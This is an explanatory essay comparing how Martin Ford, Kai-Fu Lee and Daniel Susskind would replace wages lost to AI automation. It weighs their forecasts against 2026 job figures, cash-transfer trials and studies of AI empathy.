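# Martin Ford, Kai-Fu Lee and Daniel Susskind on replacing wages lost to automation

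## The three books and the problem they share

People have feared technological unemployment, the loss of work to machines, since at least the industrial revolution. So far, new kinds of work have always replaced the old, though often too late or too far away for the people who lost their jobs. Three widely read books argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end that pattern, and that countries where most people live on wages would then need another way to get money to them.

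Martin Ford trained as a computer engineer and founded a software firm in Silicon Valley, according to Business Today's *Interview with Martin Ford*. His *Rise of the Robots* came out in 2015 and won that year's Financial Times and McKinsey business book prize. In *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, Ford promised that the June 2026 edition would include extensive updates on generative AI and robotics.

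Kai-Fu Lee is an AI researcher turned investor who held executive posts at Apple, Microsoft and Google China. In 2009 he then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture-capital firm that backs Chinese technology companies. The first half of his *AI Superpowers* (2018) covers the rivalry between China and the United States. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, the second half covers what automation will do to workers in both countries.

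Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist and former government adviser, published *A World Without Work* in 2020. Mike Jakeman, who reviewed it for strategy+business in *A brave new workless world* (2020), found the book's forecast of too little work more convincing than its remedies.

Each author would replace lost wages differently. Ford backs a guaranteed income with rewards for education. Lee proposes a "social investment stipend" for care, community service and study. Susskind wants a larger state to pay a basic income with conditions.

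### Why the loss of wages matters so much

Most of what a modern economy produces reaches households as pay. Susskind told King in the interview *The Best Books on the Future of Work* that the labour market is the main way societies share out prosperity, and that for most people a job is the only source of income. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human labour, puts American pay at around $18 trillion a year. Ford repeats that figure in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, his August 2026 essay for In These Times.

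When a machine takes over a task, some of the income from that task may reach customers through lower prices, and the rest goes to whoever owns the machine. Susskind expects the owners to be few, because advanced AI needs so much data and computing power that only very large companies can afford it. A country could therefore grow richer while many of its people lost their claim on its wealth.

Susskind illustrates the point with John Maynard Keynes, who predicted around 1930 that economic growth would free his generation's grandchildren from the struggle for subsistence. Keynes was nearly right about the size of the economy, since world output per head is approaching $11,000 a year. But he assumed that everyone would get a share of that output without asking how they would get it.

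Much of the welfare state also depends on people having jobs. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, unemployment insurance requires a recent work record, and the size of a state pension depends on past earnings. Such schemes suit a worker between jobs. According to Jakeman's review, Susskind would not simply enlarge them because governments designed them to push people back into work, which is of little use if there is no work.

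### Four terms, with an example

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every adult, with no test of need and no duties. A guaranteed income is any scheme that keeps everyone's income above a set floor, such as paying a UBI or topping up the incomes of people who fall short. A negative income tax guarantees an income through the tax system, with a payment that is largest for people who earn nothing and shrinks as they earn more.

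If the floor is $12,000 a year and the negative income tax payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, three people would fare as follows before any other taxes.

| Earnings | UBI | Simple top-up to the floor | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 paid, $12,000 in all | $12,000 paid, $12,000 in all | $12,000 paid, $12,000 in all |
| $10,000 | $12,000 paid, $22,000 in all | $2,000 paid, $12,000 in all | $7,000 paid, $17,000 in all |
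| $40,000 | $12,000 paid, $52,000 in all | nothing paid, $40,000 in all | nothing paid, $40,000 in all |

All three schemes pay the same amount to the person with no earnings, but they treat people who work differently. Under the simple top-up, the part-time worker on $10,000 ends the year no better off than the person who earned nothing, and so has little financial incentive to take the job. The UBI avoids this but costs $36,000 for these three people, compared with $19,000 for the negative income tax and $14,000 for the top-up.

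Taxes close part of that gap. If the government funded the UBI by taxing all earnings at 50%, the part-time worker would receive $12,000 and pay $5,000 in tax, for a net gain of $7,000, the same as under the negative income tax. The two schemes can therefore leave people with the same money but look very different in a budget. They also differ in timing, because a UBI arrives every month regardless of earnings, while a negative income tax has to adjust as a person's earnings change.

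The last term is condition, meaning something a person must be or do to receive a payment. Studying and caring for a relative are things a person must do. Conditions about what a person must be are easier to overlook, and even a "universal" payment has them. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, Lee defines UBI as a stipend for each citizen regardless of need, employment or skill, which excludes residents who aren't citizens. A person who fails a condition for any payment in the table receives nothing from it, however poor they are.

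### What the authors predicted

Ford bases his forecast on the argument, made in *Rise of the Robots*, that machines are turning from tools into workers. A tool makes a worker more productive, but somebody still has to use it. To judge whether a job is exposed, Ford told National Geographic, one can ask whether what a person will do at work is predictable from what that person has done before. By this test, burger cooks and warehouse staff are exposed, and so are people who do formulaic work at a computer.

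This is also why Ford doubts that more education will solve the problem. A degree often leads to office work, which software can take over more easily than robots can take over work on a building site. The publisher's description of the 2026 edition, on the site of the bookseller Past Forward, lists attorneys, financial analysts and software developers among the workers AI is poised to replace. According to The Lavin Agency, his speakers' bureau, Ford doesn't expect new industries to absorb everyone, because the new machines will increasingly look after themselves. He also worries about who will buy the output if fewer people earn wages.

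Lee is the only one of the three to give a number, but he has stated it in ways that mean different things. His careful version is about capability. *AI Superpowers* estimates that AI could technically do 40–50% of American jobs by about 2033, and *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch* repeats the range and the year. But in his essay on UBI, Lee wrote that roughly half of all jobs "will disappear in the next decade". He told IEEE Spectrum that about half the world's jobs were "in danger" and left open whether they would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years.

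A job that a machine could do will not necessarily disappear. The machine has to be cheaper than the worker, even after the employer counts the cost of reorganising, and customers and regulators have to accept it. Even then, the job may change but survive. In Lee's favourite example, an imagined clinic, AI makes the diagnosis, doctors spend their time listening to patients, and the number of people employed as caregivers rises.

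Lee gives a reason to expect that AI's capability will lead to job losses. A trained system costs little more than its server and electricity, so a company that refuses to automate will lose to one that does. He also thinks people will have about one generation to invent new jobs, compared with the century they had after electricity. His timing could be off by decades even if he is right about the direction of change.

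Susskind gives neither a percentage nor a list of safe occupations. Economists used to divide tasks into "routine" ones, which a person can explain as a set of rules, and "non-routine" ones, which rest on judgement or instinct, and they assumed that machines could take only the routine kind. Susskind told King that this assumption failed because a machine can do a task without a person explaining the rules. A doctor cannot spell out how to recognise a cancerous freckle, but a Stanford system matched leading dermatologists by comparing each photograph with 129,450 past cases. Susskind calls the result "task encroachment", in which machines gradually and relentlessly take on more tasks, and nobody can say in advance where they will stop.

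Encroachment can put people out of work in two ways. In frictional technological unemployment, there are still enough jobs, but people may lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place, or refuse work that does not fit their idea of themselves. Susskind cites the example of American men displaced from factories who would rather stay unemployed than enter nursing, where 92.2% of the workers are women. In structural technological unemployment, there are too few jobs.

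Training helps with the skills problem up to a point, but Susskind notes that countries struggle to get more than 90% of people through secondary school or more than half through university. Training does little about the problems of place and identity, and nothing about a shortage of jobs.

Susskind expects structural technological unemployment to arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today, at different speeds in different economies. His example is British farming, where output grew almost fivefold in 150 years while the number of farm workers fell. Demand for food rose, and farms used machines to meet it. The example shows that an industry can grow without adding jobs, but it doesn't show what will happen to a whole economy, because the people who left farming found work elsewhere.

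### The forecasts against the figures of late 2026

American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, unlike in the world these books describe. But it fell from 4.1% because people left the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that about 178,000 did so that month and a million over the year. Official statistics count people as unemployed only while they are looking for work, so anyone who gives up is no longer counted. This could happen within weeks to Susskind's displaced factory worker who will not consider nursing.

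Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, also charted declines in February and July. Economists disagree about what the weak hiring means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the country is at or near full employment and has few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees an economy stuck in "low hire, low fire". Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which is some evidence against Weinberg's view, since employers who are short of workers usually bid wages up. The workforce is also shrinking, and Jakeman notes that Susskind's book does not consider what happens when the number of workers falls alongside the number of jobs.

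The most direct count of jobs lost to AI comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025, but the share blamed on AI has grown. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives the firm's count of cuts blamed on AI as 142,393 for those eleven months, or 21% of the total, and 20,992 for November alone. The count for November 2025 was 6,280 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

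These numbers should be treated with caution. November's AI count was more than 16 times October's, probably because of a few big announcements. Consumer products companies announced the most cuts of any industry that month, when Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Most of those people presumably still have their jobs. Employers also choose which reason to give, and "AI" may sound better to investors than "falling sales"; Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) said in its headline that the labour data did not support the explanation. The count can also understate AI's effect, because it misses every vacancy that a company decides not to fill. In a country with little hiring and little firing, those unfilled vacancies may account for most of AI's effect on jobs.

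Even at face value, 142,393 cuts are less than a tenth of one per cent of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls. The research summarised by 中财网 also found that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, though it found more layoffs at large companies that adopt AI and a heavier effect on people early in their careers. Which companies now cite AI for job cuts may matter more for the next few years. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers have joined the technology companies, and that they tie automation to long-term plans.

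AI has advanced further than the job figures would suggest. AI systems now write working software, complete long office tasks with little supervision and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The three authors' predictions about AI's capabilities have held up fairly well. Ford was right that educated office workers would be exposed, and Susskind was wise not to set a permanent limit on what machines could do. But Lee listed creativity among the skills that AI "cannot master", and that part of his forecast has aged badly.

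The record on actual job losses is much thinner. Lee's estimate for 2033 may well prove right, but employment figures cannot test it because it concerns what AI could do. They can test his looser claim that half of all jobs will be gone within a decade. If the decade runs from the publication of his book, that should happen by 2028, and nothing in the present figures suggests it will. Susskind's prediction of "within our lifetime" remains open, and the limited evidence looks more like friction than a general shortage of work.

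Ford explained the delay in an August 2026 interview, *Rise of the Robots: Martin Ford on AI, Jobs and Basic Income*, arguing that AI will not take most jobs until models can learn on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, hears about them and is far more useful after six months. An AI model does most of its learning before it is deployed, and then relies on the notes and instructions people give it. If Ford is right, it is more important to watch whether a system gets better at a particular job by doing it than how it scores on tests. He expects the need for on-the-job learning only to delay job losses. In an essay for In These Times that month, he called the technology "destined to displace human labor" and argued that AI companies will need to automate salaried work to earn back what they have spent. Four of the largest investors spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025 alone.

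### Four people without a wage

Whether the delay lasts three years or thirty, some people already have no wage, and the three proposals would treat them differently. Four invented cases, all in the United States, illustrate the differences.

The first is a 52-year-old call-centre worker whose employer has replaced his team with software. He has no children or other dependants, and he does not want to retrain. He would gladly take another job like his old one, but there are fewer each year.

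The second is a woman who left her job to look after her father. She works long hours without pay. Since she is not looking for a job, the unemployment rate does not include her.

The third is 19 and has no high-school diploma. He has hardly any work record to lose, and he is trying to start a career in the age group where the effects of AI seem to show first.

The last is an immigrant who arrived two years ago and has just lost her job. She is willing to work, study or volunteer, but she is not a citizen, so her claim depends first on whether the state counts her as a member.

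## Martin Ford's guaranteed income

In the last chapter of *Rise of the Robots*, Ford proposes a small income for every adult, with somewhat more for people who finish school. His worked example is $10,000 a year for everyone aged 21 to 65, and for older people who get neither a pension nor Social Security. He suggests starting lower, watching how many people give up work, and raising the payment over time.

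Ford deliberately keeps the guaranteed income low. In the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs*, he called it a "survivable income", enough to remove worries about basic survival but too little to make idleness attractive. He expects most recipients to want more money and to work part-time, start small businesses or take ordinary jobs.

Whether recipients work depends partly on what happens to the payment when they earn. Paying only people with low incomes would be cheaper, but Ford warns that it can create a poverty trap. Americans on disability benefits risk losing both their payment and their health cover if they take a job, so few go back to work. He therefore suggests reducing the payment for people with pensions or investment income, but not for those with wages or small-business profits unless these are very high. A cleaner earning $15,000 would still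 get the full $10,000 payment, while someone with $15,000 in dividends might get much less.

### The extra money for school

A guaranteed income could give struggling pupils a reason to leave school if they would receive the same payment with or without a diploma. Ford would remove this incentive by paying more to people who graduate from high school or pass an equivalent test. He told Business Today that people might also earn a supplement for community service or environmental work.

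Ford would reward education even though he doubts that it will protect people from automation. He argues that everyone benefits from having educated neighbours, and that educated people will find better uses for their free time. He gives the example of Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote without pay.

The scheme is partly conditional. Anyone of the right age and citizenship gets the floor, but the supplement depends on what a person has done. People have criticized Ford for this from both directions. Readers of his first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), accused him of wanting a nanny state, and he told Business Today that for some supporters of an unconditional payment the principle is "almost like a religion".

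Ford never says how large the supplement should be, and the strength of the incentive depends on its size. An extra $1,000 a year from age 21 to 65 would add up to about $45,000, but a 17-year-old would wait four years for the first instalment. About nine in ten American adults already have a diploma or its equivalent, so most of the money would reward a decision people made long ago. In practice, most adults would get the higher rate, and the lower rate would be a penalty for dropping out that lasted for life unless the person later passed the equivalency test.

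### Workers as customers

Ford's main economic argument is that automation could destroy the market for what the machines produce. Companies sell most of their output to ordinary households, which get most of their money from wages. If machines replace workers, that money goes to the owners of the machines, who are fewer and spend a smaller share of their income. A billionaire does not buy a thousand cars or order a thousand restaurant meals. Sales therefore fall, companies have less reason to invest, and the economy shrinks.

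Ford compares the consumer market to a lake full of fish. Every sale takes fish out, and every wage payment puts some back. A company that automates keeps fishing but returns fewer fish. No company can keep the lake stocked on its own, because keeping its workers would only leave it with higher costs than competitors that automate. He concludes that the government has to restock the lake by giving people money to spend.

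Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has disputed this since 2009. He argued that owners gain whatever income workers lose, that producers could make what the rich want, and that growth is as feasible with luxury products as with mass-market ones. Ford (2009), in *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong About “Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence”*, replied with a scenario in which a breakthrough pushes unemployment past 15% and then 20%, frightened households stop spending and paying their mortgages, and investment falls along with consumption. Owners would then have a larger share of a smaller total. Hanson answered that disruption does not have to reduce production, and Ford pointed out that production had fallen in the recent recession.

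They were partly arguing about different things. Ford described a slump, and Hanson described an economy that had already adjusted.

Hanson (2015) returned to the subject in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of *Rise of the Robots* for the libertarian magazine Reason. He said that wage inequality had grown worldwide for centuries without an economic collapse. He asked why displaced workers could not find jobs in old industries, even if new ones like Google hire few people. He thought Ford's real complaint was inequality, and called the robots "a distraction" because someone who wants more redistribution can argue for it whatever the cause of the inequality.

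This last objection goes too far, because the cause of inequality affects which remedy will work. If people are poor because they lack skills that employers want, training could help them, but it will not help if employers no longer need people. Hanson is right, though, that the case for a guaranteed income does not depend on the threat of economic collapse.

Hanson had bet $1,200, at 12–1 odds, that labour's share of American income would not fall below 40% by 2025. The official measure for non-farm businesses was still above 50% that year. His guess that human-level AI was at least two to four centuries away has held up much worse.

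### Who else could buy the output?

Economists divide spending on a country's output into consumption, investment, government purchases and exports minus imports. Suppose automation moves $100 of income from workers who would have spent $95 of it to owners who spend $60. Consumption falls by $35, and output falls too unless spending in the other categories rises to make up the difference or the owners spend more.

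According to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, Moody's Analytics found that the top 10% of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. This supports Hanson, since an economy can evidently rely heavily on a minority of buyers. But Ford argues that many of these households, which earn more than $250,000, live on professional salaries that AI threatens, and that a few owners with no need for a salary would be a much narrower base of buyers.

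Investment could fill the gap for a long time. Owners can invest unspent profits in data centres, power stations and robots, and the companies that build them need materials and equipment. In 2014 the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones suggested that if capital replaced labour entirely, growth could accelerate without limit. Ford calls that conclusion absurd because hardly anyone would have wages to spend. But he has shown only that somebody must own the income, and the owners could keep reinvesting it. An economy in which machines mostly made more machines would be strange but possible. The more realistic danger is that investors lose confidence once ordinary customers disappear, and that central banks cannot cut interest rates far enough to revive spending.

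Exports can help a single country. They cannot help the world as a whole, and automation would reduce wages among foreign customers too.

Governments can also buy things themselves, such as railways, hospitals or weapons, so the demand argument supports public spending in general as much as it supports a guaranteed income. The effect on demand also depends on how the government raises the money. In the example above, taxing the owners $100 and giving it to workers would increase consumption by only $35. A value-added tax, which Ford lists among his possible sources of revenue, would increase it by less, because ordinary shoppers would pay much of the tax through higher prices.

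The demand argument is persuasive about a sudden wave of job losses but weak as a prediction of permanent collapse. In an economy that had adjusted, the larger problem would be that most people had no claim on what it produced. Ford addresses that problem separately, arguing that technology is the work of many generations, often at taxpayers' expense, so each citizen deserves a share of the proceeds.

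### Hayek's minimum income

Ford hopes to win over conservatives by citing Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, Hayek supported a minimum income as protection against a risk that everyone shares. He argued that people had once relied on farms and extended families, but lost that support as society became more mobile. He rejected using the minimum income to make incomes more equal.

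Ford adds that cash leaves more to the market than public provision does. In an interview with Worrall (2015), *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, he said that people who need housing would look for it in the private market and have the money to pay. He fears the alternative, a growing bureaucracy that houses and feeds the unemployed.

However, Hayek's support covers only part of Ford's scheme. Hayek was concerned with people who could not earn a living in the market, and a top-up for them would satisfy him. Ford would also pay people with jobs and raise taxes on the rich to do it.

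### Safety nets and risk

Ford's second main argument is that a guaranteed income would make people more enterprising. It relies on the Peltzman effect, named after the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who reported in 1975 that car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. Ford expects people with a financial safety net to take more risks too. They might leave a dull job for a start-up or open a shop, and the payment could keep a small business running through a bad year. In an interview reproduced in Afflictor's *When You Have A Safety Net In Place*, Ford responded to the fear that everyone would become a slacker by saying, "I think the opposite might be true."

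The analogy is shaky. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat-belt laws save lives, and they found no significant evidence that wearing a belt makes drivers more reckless. People may also start more businesses without starting more good ones. Experiments that give people cash are a better test of Ford's idea than studies of drivers.

OpenResearch, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, ran the largest American trial of this kind. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, from 2020 to 2023, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, a drop of roughly 4–5%, and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their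 incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise overall. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these improvements then faded. Rhodes told Quartz that "the average effects across outcomes were limited".

A German trial had better results. The association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and researchers at the institute DIW Berlin compared them with 1,580 people who got no such payment. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. According to the results published in 2025, both groups worked about 40 hours a week. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives, had better mental health, saved more and changed jobs more often.

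The trials suggest that modest payments do not make people idle. The American reduction in hours would matter less in the future Ford expects, because he argues that people who choose to work less free up jobs for those who want them. The trials offer little evidence of a boom in new businesses. The job changes in Germany involved some risk, but much less than opening a restaurant does. A payment for life might encourage bolder choices than one that stops after three years, but it might also persuade more people to quit.

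No trial of this size can test the demand argument. The OpenResearch payments came to $12 million a year in an economy of about $30 trillion, too little to noticeably change the sales of any car maker or supermarket chain. The money came from donors instead of taxes on other consumers, and most of the people around the recipients still had wages. For the same reason, the trials cannot show whether landlords would raise rents if all their tenants had an extra $1,000 a month. Ford takes that risk seriously in cities such as New York, though he expects some people to take their payment and move somewhere cheaper.

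### What it would cost

Ford puts the gross cost of the $10,000 payment at more than $2 trillion a year. He thinks the government could save up to $1 trillion of that by cutting other anti-poverty programmes, which would leave about $1 trillion to fund.

His first figure still holds, since about 200 million Americans now meet his age rules and paying them would cost about $2 trillion. Paying all 270 million adults would cost $2.7 trillion. These sums equal 29% and 39% of federal spending in the 2025 fiscal year, which was about $7 trillion. Quartz puts the cost at $3 trillion, or three-quarters of the federal budget, but that share would be correct only for a $4 trillion budget, which the country last had around 2017.

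The saving of $1 trillion is harder to believe. Ford names food stamps, welfare, housing aid and the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. Together with cash aid for poor people who are elderly or disabled, these cost roughly $300 billion a year. The biggest programme left to cut is Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, and $10,000 would not buy a seriously ill person equivalent cover. For this reason, the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Quartz cites, calls replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea".

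The table uses the smaller saving, and assumes that the payment would stop for the best-paid fifth of recipients.

| | Ford's age rules | Every adult |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible | 200 million | 270 million |
| Gross cost at $10,000 each | $2.0 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Saved by replacing the programmes above | $0.3 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Saved by excluding the best-paid fifth | $0.4 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
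| Left to fund | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

Ford would tax the guaranteed income itself, which would recover some of the cost, and he expects faster growth to recover more. Most of the rest would have to come from new taxes. The carbon tax he suggests would raise up to $100 billion a year, and he would add income-tax bands for people who make more than $1 million.

Because of inflation, matching what $10,000 bought in 2015 now takes about $14,000, which would raise the gross cost under Ford's age rules to $2.8 trillion. But Ford argues against linking the payment to prices. If it were too generous and too many people quit, he says, prices would rise until the payment lost value and people went back to work. Those price rises would also cut the real income of everyone who had no job to go back to.

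His two main arguments also require payments of different sizes. The payment should be small to preserve the incentive to work, but it has to replace a large part of lost wages to keep mass markets going. American workers earn about $18 trillion a year, so a $2 trillion payment would replace only 11% of their pay, even before counting the taxes that fund it.

### Ford's position in 2025 and 2026

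This conflict has sharpened as Ford has turned his attention to well-paid office workers. He told Quartz in 2025 that a UBI was still the answer, because people "have to have money to buy" what machines make. But $10,000 would replace only a small part of a lost professional salary. Ford also worried that unemployment would arrive before the growth that AI companies promise. The government would then need the money just as its tax revenue fell, and a recession could slow AI development.

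The publisher's description of the 2026 edition of *Rise of the Robots* repeats that more training and education will not be enough. In his August 2026 essay for In These Times, Ford called a new social contract "inevitable". He has become more certain that wages will need a replacement, but no more hopeful about the political prospects. He told Quartz that passing a tax-funded UBI would be "extraordinarily difficult".

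Google DeepMind's 2026 policy assessment favours a negative income tax, which Ford's book treats as one form of guaranteed income. This form suits his argument about demand because it concentrates the money on people who are likely to spend it. But it also has the drawback he describes in his warning about poverty traps, because a low-paid worker would lose part of the payment with every pay rise, while Ford would let the same worker keep the whole payment.

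### The four cases under Ford's scheme

The 52-year-old call-centre worker would get $10,000 a year, plus the supplement if he has a diploma. He would not have to retrain or prove that he was looking for work, and he could keep whatever he earned from a part-time job. But the payment would replace only about a quarter of a typical call-centre wage.

The woman caring for her father would get the same. Ford regards care as a good reason to leave a job and says a basic income could help families look after elderly relatives. But she would receive his main supplement for the schooling she finished decades ago, and would get nothing extra for looking after her father.

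The 19-year-old would get nothing for two years, because the payment starts at 21 in Ford's example. After that he would receive the lower rate until he passed a high-school equivalency test. He is the only one of the four whose choices the education supplement is likely to change.

The immigrant would get nothing while she remained a non-citizen, even if she were willing to study or volunteer. Ford expects a guaranteed income to require tighter immigration rules and suggests new citizens might have to wait before they qualify. If the government helped fund the scheme by closing other programmes, she could also lose any help they now give her.

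## Kai-Fu Lee's social investment stipend

In *AI Superpowers*, as quoted in SF Magazine, Lee proposes "a decent government salary" for people who contribute outside ordinary jobs through activities that make society kinder and more creative. Care work, community service and education would qualify. He also presented the idea in a September 2018 Wall Street Journal essay adapted from the book.

Lee's other essays give examples of the work he has in mind. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times article from June 2017, he suggests taking an older person to the doctor, mentoring at an orphanage or sponsoring a member of Alcoholics Anonymous. In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, he adds helping at a blood bank and mentoring Scouts. On education, he asks in the 2017 article that people make an effort to train for a job.

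Ford keeps his payment low so that people will still want jobs. Lee's stipend has to be higher because, for many people, the activities it pays for would be their job. He does not specify the amount, the weekly hours or the tax that would fund it. He wants the participation requirement to be flexible and does not say how anyone would check that people meet it.

The number of people who would qualify is just as uncertain. Lee presents the stipend as an answer to job losses, but many people already do the things he wants to pay for. AARP, the American organisation for older people, counted 63 million family caregivers in 2025. Paying each of them $35,000, about what a home care aide earns, would cost $2.2 trillion a year, not including payments to students and volunteers. Limiting the stipend to displaced workers would cost less, but it would pay a former accountant to look after his mother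 and exclude a neighbour who has been doing the same unpaid for ten years.

### What Lee rejects and what he accepts

Lee only partly opposes basic income, though he is often described as an opponent. In his essay on UBI, he asked whether governments should give everyone $10,000 and answered "Absolutely not." He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders picture displaced workers as people like themselves, who would use the money to start companies. He expects most displaced workers to move into another job that machines will soon take, like a factory worker who retrains as a truck driver.

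But the first item on his list in that essay is to guarantee subsistence, so that nobody lacks food, shelter or basic health care. In his slides for a talk, *The Era of AI* (2020), he recommends "Minimum Basic Services (not UBI)" alongside the stipend. He has also said that some guaranteed income may be needed. In an interview extract posted by Towson University, he says he has "many concerns" about UBI but calls some form of redistribution inevitable.

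He therefore accepts a minimum level of support for everyone and opposes a UBI as the final answer. Someone who refused to volunteer or study would lose the salary but should still have somewhere to live. Lee doesn't explain how much of that minimum support would be cash.

Lee's objection to UBI also applies to the part of the stipend that pays people to retrain. If displaced workers can't tell which occupations will last, they may choose the wrong course even if the government pays them to take it. The stipend would at least support them while they tried another.

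### From 2017 to 2026

The 2017 article called the payment a "conditional universal basic income", though it would go only to people in financial need. Recipients would have to train or commit to a certain number of hours of voluntary "service of love". Lee wanted to fund it by taxing wealthy companies. He warned that tax rates would have to be high, since the government would also lose the income tax that displaced workers used to pay.

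By 2018 Lee defined the payment as a salary, and his definition no longer mentioned financial need. Recipients would therefore be treated as having earned the money, whereas a benefit for poor people implies that they have failed to support themselves.

Lee then wrote about the stipend less. It was still in the 2020 slides, but in his New York Times article later that year, he asked governments to subsidise vocational courses and did not mention the stipend. *AI 2041*, the 2021 book of stories and forecasts he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan, depicts a "job reallocation" industry that serves displaced workers.

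In August 2026 Lee published a Chinese book on what AI offers chief executives, organisations and individuals. He also wrote an accompanying article for the People's Daily, *靠什么赢在AI时代* ("What it takes to win in the AI era", 2026). In it he mentions UBI and a "social value allowance" for work whose worth commercial revenue cannot measure. The allowance closely resembles his stipend, but he attributes both ideas to "some people" and moves on to career advice. He advises readers to look for the least standardised tasks, take positions where they are responsible for the result, and build relationships of trust. He also argues that even if AI does 80% of the work, people's opportunities and incomes could multiply.

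Lee was less optimistic in December. According to Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, he called his old forecast of job losses "very conservative" and proposed taxing the wealth AI creates and giving the proceeds to displaced workers. He did not say that they should have to do anything in return. He added that poor countries would struggle because they have no AI tycoons to tax. In 2017 he had expected such countries to become economic dependants of China or the United States, accepting welfare subsidies in exchange for access to their users.

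Lee no longer campaigns for the stipend, though he has not renounced it. The tax on AI's profits is the part of his programme that has lasted.

### The argument from meaning

Lee bases his case for the stipend on the claim that a job gives people more than money. He told IEEE Spectrum that most people see their work as their contribution to the world. If the government simply replaced their pay, he said, some would retire happily, but a large number would become depressed, and some would turn to drugs or suicide. He concludes that people need a new way to contribute and that paid service can provide one. He thinks machines cannot love, so he expects there will always be enough for people to do.

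Unemployment makes people unhappier than the loss of income alone can explain. Lee offered a reason in *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that society had "brainwashed" people into equating work with the meaning of life. He learned otherwise when he had cancer and regretted the time he had not spent with his family.

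German data support this view of the problem. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. If much of the pain of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm, a society with few jobs might relieve that pain by changing the norm instead of creating substitute work.

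The best evidence for Lee's proposal comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One did paid work, another received the same value in cash without working, and the third served as a comparison. Work improved people's mental well-being much more than cash alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

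This experiment is close to a direct test of whether cash can replace a job, and cash did worse than work. But the refugees had few other ways to fill their days, whereas a laid-off American might have friends, a garden and a car. The American and German cash trials can't settle whether cash can replace a job, because most of their recipients kept working. The Bangladeshi experiment also didn't test whether a salary adds meaning to something a person already does for love.

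### Can machines care?

Lee states the last part of his argument in absolute terms. In the essay on coexistence, he wrote that love "will always differentiate us from AI". Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that, at the launch of his 2026 book, he said AI can never replace the trust and care people build with one another.

Machines can now write messages that people find caring, whether or not the machines feel anything. In January 2025, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reported the finding in its title and described an earlier experiment in which AI replies made people feel more supported than human replies did. That advantage disappeared when people believed an AI had written the replies. When the replies were accurately labeled, people felt equally supported by both kinds.

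*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. The researchers told 255 participants that the advice they read came from an AI and 245 that it came from a person, whatever its real source. The AI label reduced the average rating for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08, a small effect. Whether an AI or a person wrote the advice made no significant difference to that rating. On motivational empathy, roughly the wish to help, AI-written advice scored 4.28 and human-written advice 3.93.

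These results undermine the claim that AI cannot provide comfort, at least in writing. They are consistent with a more modest claim, that people want comfort from another person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* supports this second claim. Lee argued similarly when an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked about counselling apps. He said many people would not accept AI care even if it were adequate, so human care would provide work for at least "a couple of decades".

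That preference may not last. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that receiving support from AI changed people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. It also notes that people who turn to AI for emotional support often have no human support available. A stipend could therefore supply company to people who now have only a chatbot, which is a better argument for Lee than his claim about love.

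Written messages are also a small part of care. A frail man needs someone to lift him, wash him and notice that he has stopped eating. Lee said at his book launch that robots are not nearly as capable as AI models. For now, this protects physical care from automation more than any affection that only humans can offer. If robots catch up and the people receiving care come to prefer them, paid companions would be doing work that exists only to justify their pay, and they would probably realize this.

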